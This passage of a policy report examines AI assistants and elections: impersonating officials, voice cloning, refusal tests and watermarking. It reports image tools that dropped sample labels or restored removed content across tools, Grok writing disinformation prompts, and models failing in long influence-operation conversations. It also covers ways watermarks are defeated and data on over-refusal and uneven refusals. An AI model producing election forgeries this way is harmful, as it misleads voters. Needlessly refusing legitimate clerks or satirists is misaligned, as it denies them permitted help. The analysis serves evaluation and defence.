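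If the same person asks on October 21, the assistant should instead begin with "You can still register in person through Election Day," and then explain where to go and what to bring. If the answer began with "The deadline was October 19," which is true for online registration, a discouraged voter might stop reading there.

In states without this option, the assistant should say that registration for this election has closed and suggest that the person check whether they are already registered, since people sometimes forget signing up at a motor vehicle office. It should link to the election office so the person can ask about exceptions, such as the later deadlines some states give military voters. It should also give the registration deadline for the next election, if there is one. A person who believes they registered on time but can't find their name should call the office before going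 to vote.

The assistant may also fail to get a date, or find two that conflict. If the data service doesn't respond, the assistant should say that it couldn't confirm the deadline and give the office's link and phone number. If the service gives October 19 and the state's page gives October 16, the assistant should mention both dates and advise the voter to act by the 16th. If the voter asks on October 17, the assistant should advise them to call the office or try to register online that day, because the later date might be correct.

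## Requests to write or speak as an official: what to refuse and what to help with

Most people who ask an assistant to write as an official don't want to fool anyone. Students argue as senators, novelists write speeches for governors, and press secretaries draft for the people who employ them. An assistant can help with almost all of these requests when they are for text. It has to be more careful when a user wants a cloned voice or a realistic picture, or wants voters to think the result is real.

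### Parody and fiction

An assistant should write parody willingly. A mock speech by a governor can use the governor's catchphrases, exaggerate real positions and stay in the first person throughout. If the user wants a mock press release, the assistant should leave out the press office's real phone number and letterhead, which add nothing to the joke and could make the release look real to someone who sees it out of context.

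Satirists can object that deadpan humor has to look real for at least a few lines and that a warning at the top ruins the joke. This is a fair objection on most subjects, since a reader who briefly believes that the governor has banned casseroles isn't harmed and can easily learn the truth. But someone who believes a joke about the election date until after the election has lost the chance to vote. The assistant can therefore write deadpan parody about casseroles or taxes, as long as it leaves out false details about when, where or how to vote.

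If a novelist wants a thriller scene in which a real sitting senator orders a burglary, the assistant can write it. It should decline to turn the same dialogue into a "leaked transcript" with a date and a file number for posting online, because an official-looking document would do much more than the dialogue alone to persuade readers that the conversation took place. Someone could falsely claim to be a novelist and copy the dialogue out of the scene, but they would gain little, because invented dialogue is easy to write without help.

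### Debate practice and history

In debate practice, the assistant should argue as the senator would, and argue well, because a weak opponent is no use to a student. But it may make up positions, leaving the student believing that the senator opposes a bill she voted for. To limit this, the assistant can look up the senator's record first, then step out of the role at the end and list which arguments the senator has actually made. If the student asks the imitation senator when voter registration closes, the assistant should give the real deadline.

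A student rehearsing a debate with a senator needs an opponent who dodges questions and attacks weak answers. An assistant can do this by playing the senator, but not by summarizing the senator's views. Some teachers would still prefer a third-person summary because it avoids attributing invented words to a real person, and a summary is better for a research paper.

Historical figures raise fewer problems, since few people would mistake a speech in Abraham Lincoln's voice for current voting instructions. The assistant should distinguish documented quotations from lines it wrote, because students may copy either into an essay. It should decline to forge a letter that the user plans to present as a discovery. Politicians who died recently are a harder case, because a late governor's cloned voice endorsing a candidate could sway voters who admired him, and he can't deny having said it. If the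 request concerns a current election, the assistant should treat a recently deceased politician as it would a living one.

### Drafting for the official's own office

A mayor's staff may send hundreds of letters a month in the mayor's name. The assistant should write these in the first person and leave a bracketed blank for any fact it lacks, such as the amount of a grant, instead of inventing it. If a staff member asks it to write "I have personally reviewed your case" and mentions that the mayor hasn't, the assistant should suggest "my office has reviewed your case."

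A constituent who receives a letter from the mayor mainly needs to know that the office stands behind what it promises, which requires someone in the office to read it before it goes out. Critics may say that AI-drafted letters deceive constituents, who think the mayor wrote to them, but staff were writing such letters long before AI.

Officials can also agree to the use of their faces and voices. CJR's *Cuomo Deepfaked Himself. You Can Too* (2025) describes an ad that Andrew Cuomo's campaign for mayor of New York released in October 2025, with AI-made scenes of him operating a subway train and washing skyscraper windows. Because his own campaign released the ad, nobody was impersonating him.

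A typed claim of consent is weak evidence, and voice companies can ask for stronger proof. ElevenLabs' *Strengthening and protecting elections* (2026) describes a check in which the user reads a newly generated script aloud, and software compares that recording with the voice sample the user wants to clone. A stranger with a clip from the governor's last speech should fail this check. The company also screens samples against a list of "No Go Voices," designed to block clones of public officials, candidates and other well-known people. A governor who wanted to record a newsletter for blind constituents in her own cloned voice would need a way around that block, such as an account the company had verified with her office.

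### Security training

Election offices face impersonation, so they need to practice handling it. In April 2026, the Federal Voting Assistance Program, which helps military and overseas Americans vote, warned election officials about emails that posed as its newsletter and linked to malicious sites (*Phishing Campaign Impersonating FVAP.gov*, 2026). This impersonation required no cloned voice or fake video.

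For a training course, the assistant can write a sample phishing email with an invented agency, a link that goes nowhere and notes on each trick. It should decline to prepare a working campaign, with a real agency's name, a page that collects passwords and a list of recipients, unless it has evidence that the request comes from a real security team.

An annotated example of a fake message can teach staff to check any message that pressures them to act, using a source they find themselves and never the link or number in the message. Max Gannon of the security company Cofense gives this advice in *Scammers clone candidates' voices to steal cash and voter data* (Markovic, 2026). He also says AI has "erased the clumsy mistakes" that used to give scams away, so security trainers could object that staff who practice on obvious fakes learn to catch only those. The habit Gannon recommends doesn't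 depend on spotting mistakes, but an office that also wants a realistic drill can run one through a verified account and tell staff afterward.

### Messages meant to pass as genuine

When a user admits that the clerk's notice about Precinct 4 is false, the assistant should refuse to write it, but how it refuses also matters. Suppose the user wants the correct date and hours in the notice, so most of it would be true. A good reply might read:

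> I can't write this notice, because it would send people in Precinct 4 to the wrong place. I can write a reminder in your own name with the correct polling place, its hours, and a link to the county's polling-place lookup.

In this reply, the assistant states the problem in one sentence, doesn't lecture, and offers something that would help voters. It also changes the sender, because the user could turn a notice from the clerk with the right address into a false one by changing a single line. A template with "[new location]" in it, or a finished notice with "SAMPLE" across the top, would be just as easy to misuse.

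Image tools have made this mistake. The Brennan Center for Justice tested several between February and August 2026, including by asking ChatGPT for a fake Department of Homeland Security memo. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that a slower, more deliberate version declined but offered a memo marked "FICTIONAL/SAMPLE," and wouldn't remove the mark. The fast version then removed it. Lawrence Norden, who co-wrote the study, recalled in an interview that ChatGPT had also proposed a "Department of Hypothetical Security," which the fast version changed back to the real department "in a second" (Hendrix, 2026, *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*).

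In another test, Runway, a video and image generator, produced a scene of someone tampering with mail but replaced the ballots with ordinary letters. The researchers uploaded the image to Gemini and asked it to put the ballots back, which it did. A partial refusal therefore does little good if the user can restore the missing part with another tool. When the missing part is small, the assistant should make something different or nothing at all.

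The assistant should also remember the admission for the rest of the conversation. If the user then asks for a blank sheet of county letterhead, or says the whole thing was a joke and asks again, the assistant should still decline, but it should answer if the user asks where their own polling place is.

Refusing to write a notice that the user admits is false rarely affects honest users, since few of them would say that about their notice. It also denies the deceiver a polished layout, a Spanish translation and fifty versions for fifty precincts, which would take much longer to make by hand. Refusal won't stop someone who types the notice themselves or doesn't tell the assistant that it's false.

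### Text, cloned voices and images

An AI tool should require stronger evidence of consent to clone someone's voice than to write text in their name, because cloning adds far more to what users could do alone. Most people can't imitate a president's voice, yet the fake Biden audio in the New Hampshire robocall reportedly cost $1 and took less than 20 minutes to make, according to the Brennan Center's *Preparing to Fight AI-Backed Voter Suppression* (2024). People also tend to trust a voice they recognize without checking anything else.

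Images can make a false claim look like evidence. Norden told Hendrix that image tools often added government seals and real officials the researchers hadn't asked for. A user who wanted a generic memo could therefore end up with a forgery. Norden also said that the text in the pictures, which used to give fakes away, had become very convincing.

| Medium | What the tool adds | Default when nobody has shown consent |
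|---|---|---|
| Text | Speed, polish, translation and many versions | Write it, unless something suggests deception |
| Cloned voice | A voice that listeners recognize and the user can't produce | Write the script, and offer a neutral voice |
| Realistic image or video | Seals, letterhead, a familiar face, an event that never happened | Offer an invented official or a clearly drawn version |

These defaults would block some lawful satire, including a video like Christopher Kohls's parody of Kamala Harris. A company can reasonably be stricter than the law here, because anyone can cut a clip and remove its context. This does hurt satirists, since a Harris parody is less funny in a neutral voice. A company that can reliably keep a parody label attached has less reason to require a neutral voice.

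A fake recording can mislead people even when the person shown really wrote the words. The National Republican Senatorial Committee released a video in which an AI-generated likeness of James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for Senate in Texas, reads social media posts that Talarico wrote years ago. The American Prospect (2026) points out that viewers could miss the tiny "AI Generated" label and think he had recorded the video himself. An assistant asked for such a video could instead make one in which a narrator reads the posts as they appear on screen with their dates. Voters would learn the same facts about Talarico without seeing a fake recording of him.

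So far, many impostors who use AI to imitate officials have wanted money or information. In mid-2025, someone posing as Secretary of State Marco Rubio sent AI-made voice and text messages to foreign ministers, a governor and a member of Congress. That December, the FBI said similar impersonations of senior officials dated back to 2023 and had also targeted officials' relatives and acquaintances, CyberScoop reported. In July 2026, the bureau warned about scammers who posed as its staff and used AI-made videos of senior FBI officials, according to McDonald Hopkins' *FBI renews warning on AI-generated deepfakes impersonating law enforcement*.

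In October 2026, the FBI warned about scammers who use AI voices, images and messages to pose as candidates, campaigns and government bodies, mostly to trick people into donating. In one scheme, scammers text or email people to say they aren't registered to vote, with a link to a fake state registration page that steals their personal details. People who fill in the form may also believe they have registered and find out at the polls that they haven't.

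### Whether the tools block officials' likenesses

Image tools have done poorly in independent tests. In 2024, the Center for Countering Digital Hate tested Midjourney, ChatGPT Plus and two other generators, and reported in *Fake Image Factories* that they produced election disinformation in 41% of cases. Two years later, every tool in the Brennan Center's study made at least some convincing fakes, including a fake federal memo about millions of ineligible voters. The studies used different prompts and tools, so their results can't be compared as rates, but the newer fakes had fewer visible flaws.

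The Brennan Center's researchers repeated their image tests in October. Of the six generators, only OpenAI's showed a real improvement in safety, according to *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever* (Ahmed and Doyle, 2026). The fast version of ChatGPT now drew the Homeland Security memo as a cartoon, and the slower version refused to draw it. Meta AI got worse and made a fake executive order on mail voting that it had refused to make in April, though it garbled some of the words.

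The researchers had also asked chatbots to write 100 prompts for image tools. Most declined, recognizing the request as an attempt to spread disinformation. Grok wrote all 100 after noting that election disinformation was not on its list of disallowed activities. A company that wants its model to refuse such requests should therefore say so in the model's instructions.

These tests mostly involved invented events and forged documents, so they show less about whether a tool will refuse to generate a particular secretary of state's face. Video generators seem to have become more permissive about faces. An analysis by Columbia University's Tow Center, published by CJR in 2025, found that platforms were normalizing AI-made videos of public figures, which had once been off-limits.

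There is less independent evidence about voices. ElevenLabs lists several safeguards, including tracing a recording back to the account that made it, but gives no figures for how often its block on officials' voices works. The block is likely to be weakest for local officials such as county clerks, whose voices would do the most harm in a fake polling-place call, because there are thousands of them and few are as easy to recognize as a president. The live voice check doesn't have this weakness because it compares the user's voice with the sample, no matter whose voice the sample is. An evaluator should test both safeguards with recordings of national politicians and of volunteers from local election offices.

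### Chatbots that speak as a politician

OpenAI's February 2023 usage policies allowed developers to simulate a living person if that person explicitly consented or the product carried a clear "simulated" or "parody" label. The policies exempted chatbots that depicted historical public figures but didn't define "historical." They also banned political campaigning, so a labeled imitation of a senator was acceptable in a classroom but not in a campaign.

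In January 2024, OpenAI said users could not create chatbots that posed as candidates, government agencies or officials such as secretaries of state, according to Fung's *OpenAI sets rules to combat election misinformation. It’s been tried before*. Within days, it enforced its rules against Dean.Bot, which used ChatGPT to talk with voters as Dean Phillips, a congressman running against Joe Biden in the Democratic primary. The startup Delphi had built the bot for a political action committee that two Silicon Valley entrepreneurs started to support Phillips.

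Users had to agree to a notice that Dean.Bot was an AI tool and not the real Phillips before using it, but Phillips had not consented to the imitation. OpenAI suspended Delphi's account, citing its bans on political campaigning and on "impersonating an individual without consent," as quoted in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Bans Developer Of Bot That Impersonated US Congressman Dean Phillips*. Delphi's co-founder said the company hadn't understood that the committee supporting Phillips could not coordinate with him. A supporter outside the campaign therefore can't easily get the permission that a consent rule requires.

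By 2026, OpenAI had barred campaigns from running any public-facing chatbot, so a candidate's consent no longer made a difference. Supporters of Dean.Bot had argued that such bots could educate voters in an entertaining way. A candidate for a small county office might add that a chatbot could answer voters at midnight, when volunteers couldn't, and that candidates who consent should be free to use one.

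Consent works well for a finished message because the candidate can review it first, as Cuomo could with his ad before his campaign released it. But a candidate who agrees to a chatbot hasn't read the answers it will give. Bayar (2026), in *Political Campaigns Are Using Generative AI for Conversations with Voters*, warns that voters may get false information or promises the campaign doesn't endorse. If a chatbot speaking as the candidate promises to repave Elm Street, the voter can't tell whether the candidate agrees, even if a disclaimer says the voter is talking to software.

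An operator whose model provider allows campaign chatbots can reduce the problem by having the bot speak about the candidate rather than as the candidate. For example, the bot could say "Her transportation plan would repave Elm Street" and link to the plan, which gives the voter more information than a first-person promise and a way to check it. The bot should use official data to answer questions about voting, as any other assistant should.

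An official body can offer a voice assistant without imitating anyone, as Brazil's Superior Electoral Court has done. The court, which forbids campaigns from simulating conversations with candidates, worked with ElevenLabs to add speech to its own Electoral Assistant before the October 2026 elections. Citizens can ask it questions aloud through the court's website, app or WhatsApp channels. Unlike Phillips with Dean.Bot, the court has consented to the assistant, controls the information it gives, and can correct wrong answers.

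A chatbot's makers can get around one supplier's ban by switching to another model. One of the committee's founders told the Washington Post that Delphi had replaced ChatGPT in Dean.Bot with open-source technology, although Delphi also took the bot down after the suspension. Anyone determined to run an unauthorized candidate chatbot in 2026 could use an open model on their own computer, without an account that a company could close.

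### What refusal tests prove

In 2024, researchers at Britain's Alan Turing Institute published DisElect, an early test of whether language models refuse to help with election disinformation. It contained 2,200 prompts for a disinformation campaign and 50 ordinary election questions. Half of the campaign prompts were for content about voting, such as a news article claiming that the election date had changed in a particular town or a tweet complaining that fingerprints now counted as voter ID. Most of the rest were for false claims about members of Parliament.

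Williams, Burke-Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, found that only three of 13 models explicitly refused more than 10% of the prompts in any part of the test. Overall, the models refused 12.4% of the prompts about politicians and 6.8% of those about voting. If false voting instructions do more lasting harm than a rumor about a politician, models should refuse the voting prompts more often than the ones about politicians.

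One hundred of the voting prompts asked only for the profile of a left-wing or right-wing resident of some town. These were harmless on their own, so a model had little reason to refuse them. The study is more useful for its evidence of bad refusals. Models that refused harmful prompts generally also refused some ordinary election questions, and the three that refused most were much more likely to decline to write as a right-wing person than as a left-wing one. They also refused more often when prompts were about women rather than men, and about Labour politicians rather than Conservatives. All 13 models are now obsolete, but evaluators should still check for these patterns.

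Newer models do far better on single requests. In April 2026, Anthropic reported a test with 300 harmful election requests and 300 legitimate ones, such as campaign writing. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all 600, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to all but one (99.8%). Testing both kinds of request is good design, because a model that refused everything would score only 50%.

A model that gets a perfect score on 300 harmful prompts may still fail on others. If its true failure rate were 1%, the chance of no failures in 300 independent tries would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. The test is therefore fairly good evidence that the rate is below 1%, but little evidence of how far below. At a true rate of 0.5%, the model would still get a perfect score about 22% of the time. As a rule of thumb, the highest plausible failure rate after a perfect score is 3 divided by the number of prompts, so showing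 a rate below 0.1% would take about 3,000 prompts.

A 1% failure rate matters more when users can try again. If each try were independent, someone who sent 100 versions of a request would have a 63% chance of getting at least one through. The estimate also assumes that the test prompts resemble what deceivers really send. A careful deceiver would send the same polite request for a notice as the county employee, and that request would be grouped with the 300 legitimate prompts.

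Longer conversations are harder for the models. Anthropic simulated influence operations in which a user builds up fake personas and content step by step. Opus 4.7 responded appropriately 94% of the time and Sonnet 4.6 did so 90% of the time. These failure rates of 6% and 10% are a much bigger problem than one wrong answer in 600. Someone making a fake notice might ask for a county seal, then a sample notice, then a change of address, and only the last request would be harmful.

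Later models haven't improved steadily. In July 2026, Anthropic introduced longer test conversations about election integrity, in which Claude Opus 5 gave fewer failed and borderline responses than Opus 4.8. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported election-integrity results slightly below Opus 5's, but within the margin of error. It also reported worse results in long conversations about influence operations. Opus 5.5 rarely refused benign requests.

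In tests, Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on Claude.ai, where Anthropic's safety instructions precede each conversation, than through the developer interface without them. An operator who builds a campaign-writing tool through that interface should write similar instructions and test them.

### The cost of refusing too much

Few people ask for help with election deception, so even a small rate of mistaken refusals can affect more honest users than dishonest ones. In Anthropic's sample of Claude conversations from before the midterms, about 0.002% contained a request that broke its election rules, or roughly one for every 255 conversations about elections or voting. If Claude refused every such request and also wrongly refused 1% of the other election and voting conversations, about seven in ten of its refusals would go to people who had done nothing wrong.

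The estimate is rough because 0.002% of a sample of 250,000 conversations is only about five, and Anthropic could count only the violations it recognized. The proportion could also be quite different among requests to write as an official, since most election conversations are questions that a model would be unlikely to refuse. But Anthropic again described misuse as rare after the election, and misuse would have to be much more common to change the basic point.

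Wrongly helping with an imitation can do more harm than wrongly refusing one, because a fake notice can mislead a whole precinct, while a comedian who is refused can still write the joke without help. This is a good reason for strict rules on cloned voices, where one successful fake could reach thousands of phones, but a weaker reason to refuse text.

Mistaken refusals also hurt some users more than others. A large state agency has lawyers and a communications staff, but a town clerk with one part-time assistant may most need help drafting a notice on the day a polling place floods. If the AI refuses, the clerk may write the notice in a hurry and leave out the hours or a phone number. When asked for satire, a model may mock one party's governor but refuse to mock the other's, as the early models in DisElect treated political personas unevenly.

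An evaluator can measure both problems with matched requests, such as for the same parody of a Republican and a Democratic governor, or the same flood notice from a state agency and a town clerk. People experienced with parody or public notices should then judge the results, because an assistant can comply and still write a parody with no jokes or a notice with too many warnings to be usable.

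## Marking what the assistant produces

Once a user copies a notice or downloads a recording, the assistant can no longer refuse, ask a question or correct a date, but a provenance mark (a label, watermark or signed metadata) can stay with the content.

### How each kind of mark works

A visible or spoken label works without software, as long as the reader or listener notices it. *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) sets out how companies can follow the European Union's labeling rules. Under the code, pictures get an icon built around the letters "AI," and fake recordings begin with a short spoken disclaimer. Longer recordings should repeat the disclaimer where appropriate, because someone may share only a clip. OpenAI says ChatGPT will put a visible mark on a picture if the user asks for one. But a person who plans to fool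 voters won't ask, and anyone can crop a label out of the corner of a picture.

Signed metadata is a record stored inside the file. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, or C2PA, and its records are called Content Credentials. When an image tool saves a picture, it records which tool made the picture and when, then signs the record with a secret cryptographic key. The signature also covers a digital fingerprint of the picture, so a checking program can tell who issued the record and whether the picture has changed since.

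Camera makers and news organizations also use C2PA, so a credential alone doesn't mean that AI was involved. OpenAI's *Content provenance* explains that the company's checker reports a match only when the credential names OpenAI as the issuer and records that AI generated the content.

A hidden watermark is part of the content itself. Google DeepMind's SynthID changes an image or sound in ways that people don't notice but detection software can recognize. A screenshot loses the file's metadata but may keep the watermark.

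A text watermark has to be encoded in the choice of words. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and", where the next word could be "overcast" or "grey". Normally the choice depends on a random number. With the watermark, it depends on a secret key and the few words before it. The result still looks random to a reader, but someone with the key can check how often the word choices in a passage match the key.

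Marked text is easier to detect in longer passages, as a simplified example shows. Suppose a passage contains 100 free choices between two equally good words. Unmarked text will agree with the key about 50 times, and suppose marked text agrees 60 times on average. If the detector may wrongly flag no more than 1% of unmarked passages, it needs at least 63 agreements, so it will miss most marked passages of this length. With 400 choices, it needs at least 224 agreements and marked passages average 240, so it will catch about 95% of them.

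An assistant writing a notice that Precinct 4 now votes at the high school has very few free choices, because the precinct, the address, the date and the name of the office must match the user's request exactly.

| What happens to the content | Visible or spoken label | Hidden watermark | C2PA metadata |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screenshot of an image | Stays unless someone crops it | Often survives | Lost |
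| Re-upload to a social platform | Stays if it is part of the image | May survive, but heavy compression can destroy it | Depends on the platform |
| Recording played over the phone | Stays if the caller leaves the disclaimer in | Uncertain, since compression and noise weaken it | Lost, because the call carries sound and not a file |
| Text copied into a message | Lost unless the user copies it too | Stays while the wording does, if the passage is long enough | None, because plain text can't carry it |

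### Checking a suspicious file

OpenAI began adding C2PA metadata to its images in 2024 and SynthID watermarks in May 2026. *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (OpenAI, 2026) explains why the company uses both. Metadata can describe how someone made or edited a file, but uploading the file or changing its format can remove the metadata. A watermark carries much less information but is harder to lose. On July 31, OpenAI extended SynthID to audio.

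Anyone can upload an image, an audio file or a PDF to OpenAI's public checking tool, which looks for signals from the company's products. Suppose a county clerk hears about a recording in which her voice gives voters the wrong address. If she can get a copy and the tool finds a watermark, she has good evidence to show a local radio station. If the tool finds nothing, she learns very little, because the clip may be too short, a phone line may have damaged the signal, or the caller may have used another company's product. OpenAI tells users to treat that result as an absence of evidence, not as proof that a person made the file.

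She could also try other checkers. Bernard notes that Gemini can identify SynthID in uploaded images, video and audio. Search Engine Journal reports that Google has named ElevenLabs, Apple and NVIDIA among its watermarking partners. Anthropic has a free checker for files Claude produced. But a caller who cloned the clerk's voice with an open model on a home computer could leave out every mark, and then no company's checker would help her.

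A positive result is easy to misread as well. According to OpenAI, it doesn't show how much of the content AI produced, who made it, or whether it is accurate. A genuine poster that an election office tidied up with ChatGPT could get the same result as a forged one. A reporter who treats "OpenAI signal detected" as "fake" might tell voters to ignore a real change of polling place.

C2PA could help more if election offices signed their own notices. A county could publish a PDF with a credential issued to the clerk's office, and a newspaper could use it to check that the notice was genuine. This wouldn't protect many voters directly, since few will inspect a file's credentials and text messages don't carry any. It would take years before a missing signature suggested that a notice was fake, because most genuine notices wouldn't have one.

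### Why plain text is the hardest to mark

In the fall of 2026, whether a text had a watermark depended on which assistant wrote it and where. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* described watermarks on text from supported Claude models worldwide. Google marked text from the Gemini app. OpenAI marked ChatGPT's text only in the European Union, although businesses elsewhere that built on its models could turn on the watermark. A notice that ChatGPT wrote for someone in Ohio therefore had no watermark.

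Even a watermarked notice will often be too short for the watermark to be detected. The EU code exempts very short text, and OpenAI puts the limit at 200 tokens (words or pieces of words), or about 150 English words. The fake "Elections Canada" call in Guelph needed only a reason, a new address, a hotline number and an apology.

OpenAI's detector catches about 80% of watermarked 200-token passages when the company sets it to wrongly flag 1% of unmarked text. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* that changing a quarter of the words cuts the rate to 17%. Someone rewriting a draft to sound more like the local clerk could easily change that many words without trying to remove the watermark.

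Translation also weakens the watermark, and detection varies with the language of the original text. In a test with 500 prompts in each of the EU's 24 official languages, OpenAI found detection rates ranging from 69.0% in Spanish to 42.2% in Romanian, before it strengthened the signal in languages where detection was weaker. English was one of the 24, so its rate was at most 69%, and the 80% figure must come from different passages or settings.

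These rates would cause trouble for an office that used the detector to screen messages. If the office received 1,000 messages about an election, 50 of them watermarked ChatGPT text of about 200 tokens and 950 unmarked, the detector would flag about 40 of the 50 and about 10 of the others, so one flag in five would be wrong. If the senders had changed a quarter of the words, it would correctly flag only about 8 or 9, and more than half of its flags would be wrong. The office also couldn't tell from a flag whether a message gave the right polling place.

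An American election office may not be able to run such a check anyway. OpenAI lets research and academic institutions apply to use its text detector. Anthropic's is open to more kinds of groups, including regulators, the media and fact-checkers, but it is still in private preview. Byrne (2026) reports in *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise* that Scott Aaronson, who proposed this family of watermarks in 2022 and later left OpenAI, was "disappointed" that the public still has no effective detector.

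The companies have a reason to go slowly. A public detector with these error rates would lead to false accusations, and a deceiver could use it to keep editing a notice until the watermark disappeared. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026) describes text watermarking as an early technology with "significant limitations." Because of this caution, a text watermark for now does almost nothing for a voter who receives a false notice.

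### Election images as cartoons

On October 20, two weeks before the midterms, OpenAI announced a different kind of mark. When someone asks for an image that depicts election interference or may discourage voting, its tools now produce a cartoon-like illustration instead of a realistic photograph. This is meant to make people less likely to mistake an invented scene for evidence, while still allowing illustration and social commentary.

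Drawing an image as a cartoon works better than putting a label in the corner. A cartoon of someone stuffing a ballot box still looks like a cartoon after a screenshot, a crop and ten re-uploads, and viewers don't need a tool to check it. Honest users lose little, since a newspaper can illustrate an article about election fraud with a drawing, and a satirist often prefers one.

The change does less to prevent false voting instructions, which don't have to look like photographs. Douglass Mackey's vote-by-text images were campaign graphics with a logo and a phone number, and a cartoon version would have given voters the same false instruction. OpenAI's ban on discouraging people from voting covers such images in any style. The model should therefore refuse to put a false date or voting method in the picture, rather than only change the picture's style.

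Another company's tool might also turn the cartoon back into a photograph. In the Brennan Center's tests, Gemini added ballots to a picture after Runway had left them out. An evaluator should try the stylized images in several other tools and count how many of those tools will make them realistic.

### Whether platforms show the marks

Most voters see AI-made pictures on social platforms, so a hidden mark helps them only if the platform reads it and displays a label. Meta says it looks for C2PA metadata to identify AI content that users post. That can work when the metadata arrives intact, but it won't catch a screenshot.

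Independent tests in 2025 found that platforms often failed to tell users that content was AI-made. In October, the Washington Post uploaded an AI-made video with Content Credentials to eight social platforms. Only YouTube gave viewers any sign that the video wasn't real, and it put the notice in the description. That fall, Indicator, a publication about online deception, checked 516 AI-made posts on several large platforms and found labels on only about 30%.

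Both tests are more than a year old. SynthID has become more widely used since then, which gives platforms a signal that is harder to lose, but they still have to check for it. OpenAI has offered to help social media companies use its marks when they decide which civic content to recommend. The EU code only encourages platforms to preserve metadata. Until someone repeats the tests, an assistant's maker shouldn't assume that voters will see the information in a hidden mark.

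### What labels do to belief

Even when people see a label, it may not make an AI-written message less persuasive. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument about a public policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing. The arguments moved opinion by 9.74 percentage points on average. Almost 95% of those who got a label believed it, yet the labels had no significant effect on how far people changed their views or how accurate they thought the message was.

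This result makes sense for arguments, because a good reason to pay athletes is just as good if a machine wrote it. It may apply less to a notice in a county clerk's name. Voters obey such a notice because they believe the clerk sent it, so a label saying the clerk didn't send it removes their reason to comply.

Fake video seems to keep some of its influence even when viewers know it is fake. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (2026), Clark and Lewandowsky ran three experiments with 673 people in total. Participants watched a deepfake of someone confessing to a crime or other wrongdoing, and some were explicitly warned beforehand. Most of those warned still relied on the video to judge the person's guilt, including people who said they believed the warning. The researchers couldn't rule out that some participants thought the task required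 them to use the video. Even so, the finding is a reason not to treat a small "AI" icon as permission to show a real candidate taking a bribe.

In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, Altay and Gilardi (2024) tested how 4,976 people in the United States and Britain judged news headlines. Participants rated headlines with an AI label as less accurate and were less willing to share them, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a person or a machine had written them. Labeling a headline "false" had an effect about three times as large.

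If an election office labels a real notice about a flooded polling place "AI-generated," some voters may doubt it and drive to the flooded building. The office's name, phone number and a link to its website would be more useful to them.

Labeling some items can also make people trust the unlabeled ones more. In *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020), Pennycook and colleagues showed thousands of Americans true and false headlines. People who saw fact-checkers' warnings on some of the false headlines rated the unmarked false ones as more accurate than a comparison group did, apparently because they assumed that someone had checked them. The increase was small, and the warnings were about truth, not AI, but people may make the same inference from AI labels. If most platforms label pictures from ChatGPT but miss those from an open model, the unlabeled pictures may look more genuine than they would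 if nobody labeled anything.

None of these experiments tested false voting instructions, but researchers could do so fairly cheaply. They could show people a false voting notice from an invented county with no label, with "AI-generated," or with "Not from the county clerk," and ask where they would go to vote. The researchers would have to correct the false information before participants left. The third label would probably work best, because voters need to know whether the notice came from the clerk.

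### The legal duties to mark

The broadest duty, in Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, requires companies that provide generative AI systems to put software-detectable marks on the audio, images, video and text those systems generate. The duty began on August 2, 2026, for new systems. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) describes an amendment that gave systems already on the market until December 2. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL.

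The code of practice is voluntary, but companies that sign it get a recognized way to show that they comply. It calls for both signed metadata and a hidden watermark on images, audio and video, and for a watermark alone on plain text, which can't carry metadata. The European Commission (2026) counted 266 signatories by November 18, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft. Neither xAI nor ElevenLabs was on its list. The law also applies to companies that don't sign, but they have to show in another way that their marking is adequate.

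Article 50 also requires people and organizations that use AI to disclose deepfakes, though satire and fiction need only a disclosure that doesn't spoil the work. The code lets an employer that uses a deepfake in staff training put the notice in the training materials instead. This would suit an election office that rehearses with a fake call from its director. Users must also label AI-generated text published to inform the public about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

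Stan (2026) points out in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks* that the exception for human review lets a publisher put out a fully AI-written article with no label, while Claude's hidden watermark also applies to text that the model only proofread. The exception is sensible for voting notices, because voters are protected by a named official checking the address, whoever typed the sentence. But the exception depends on review and responsibility rather than accuracy, so the labeling rule does little about a false notice that someone has read and put their name to, and other laws have to deal with those.

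The United States has no federal requirement to watermark AI content, as CEPA notes. California's AI Transparency Act requires providers whose systems have more than a million monthly users to put hidden disclosures in images, video and audio, let users add a visible disclosure, and offer a free detection tool. A 2025 amendment delayed the act's start from January to August 2, 2026, and gave large platforms until January 2027 to start showing users the provenance data they find. The act doesn't cover text, so a company can comply with it and still produce an unmarked polling-place notice.

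State disclaimer rules for political ads require the advertiser to add the disclaimer. Florida's law, for example, requires a prescribed sentence about generative AI on political ads that appear to show a real person doing something that never happened, if the maker intends to injure a candidate or mislead people about a ballot issue. Like many bans on candidate deepfakes, it would not cover a deepfake of a clerk announcing the wrong polling place.

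In February 2024, less than three weeks after Steve Kramer's fake Biden calls, the FCC ruled that AI-generated voices are "artificial" voices under the 1991 federal robocall law. Callers therefore generally need a person's consent before using one to call their cell phone, and the message must say who is responsible for the call. The ruling doesn't require callers to say that AI made the voice, so a campaign could still call consenting supporters in the candidate's cloned voice without telling them it was cloned.

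In *McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson* (2025), the Supreme Court held that trial courts don't have to follow the FCC's reading of the robocall law. That probably changes little here, because a computer-generated voice is artificial in the ordinary sense of the word. But a defendant can still ask a court to decide for itself whether the law covers such a voice.

### What a mark can do about each harm

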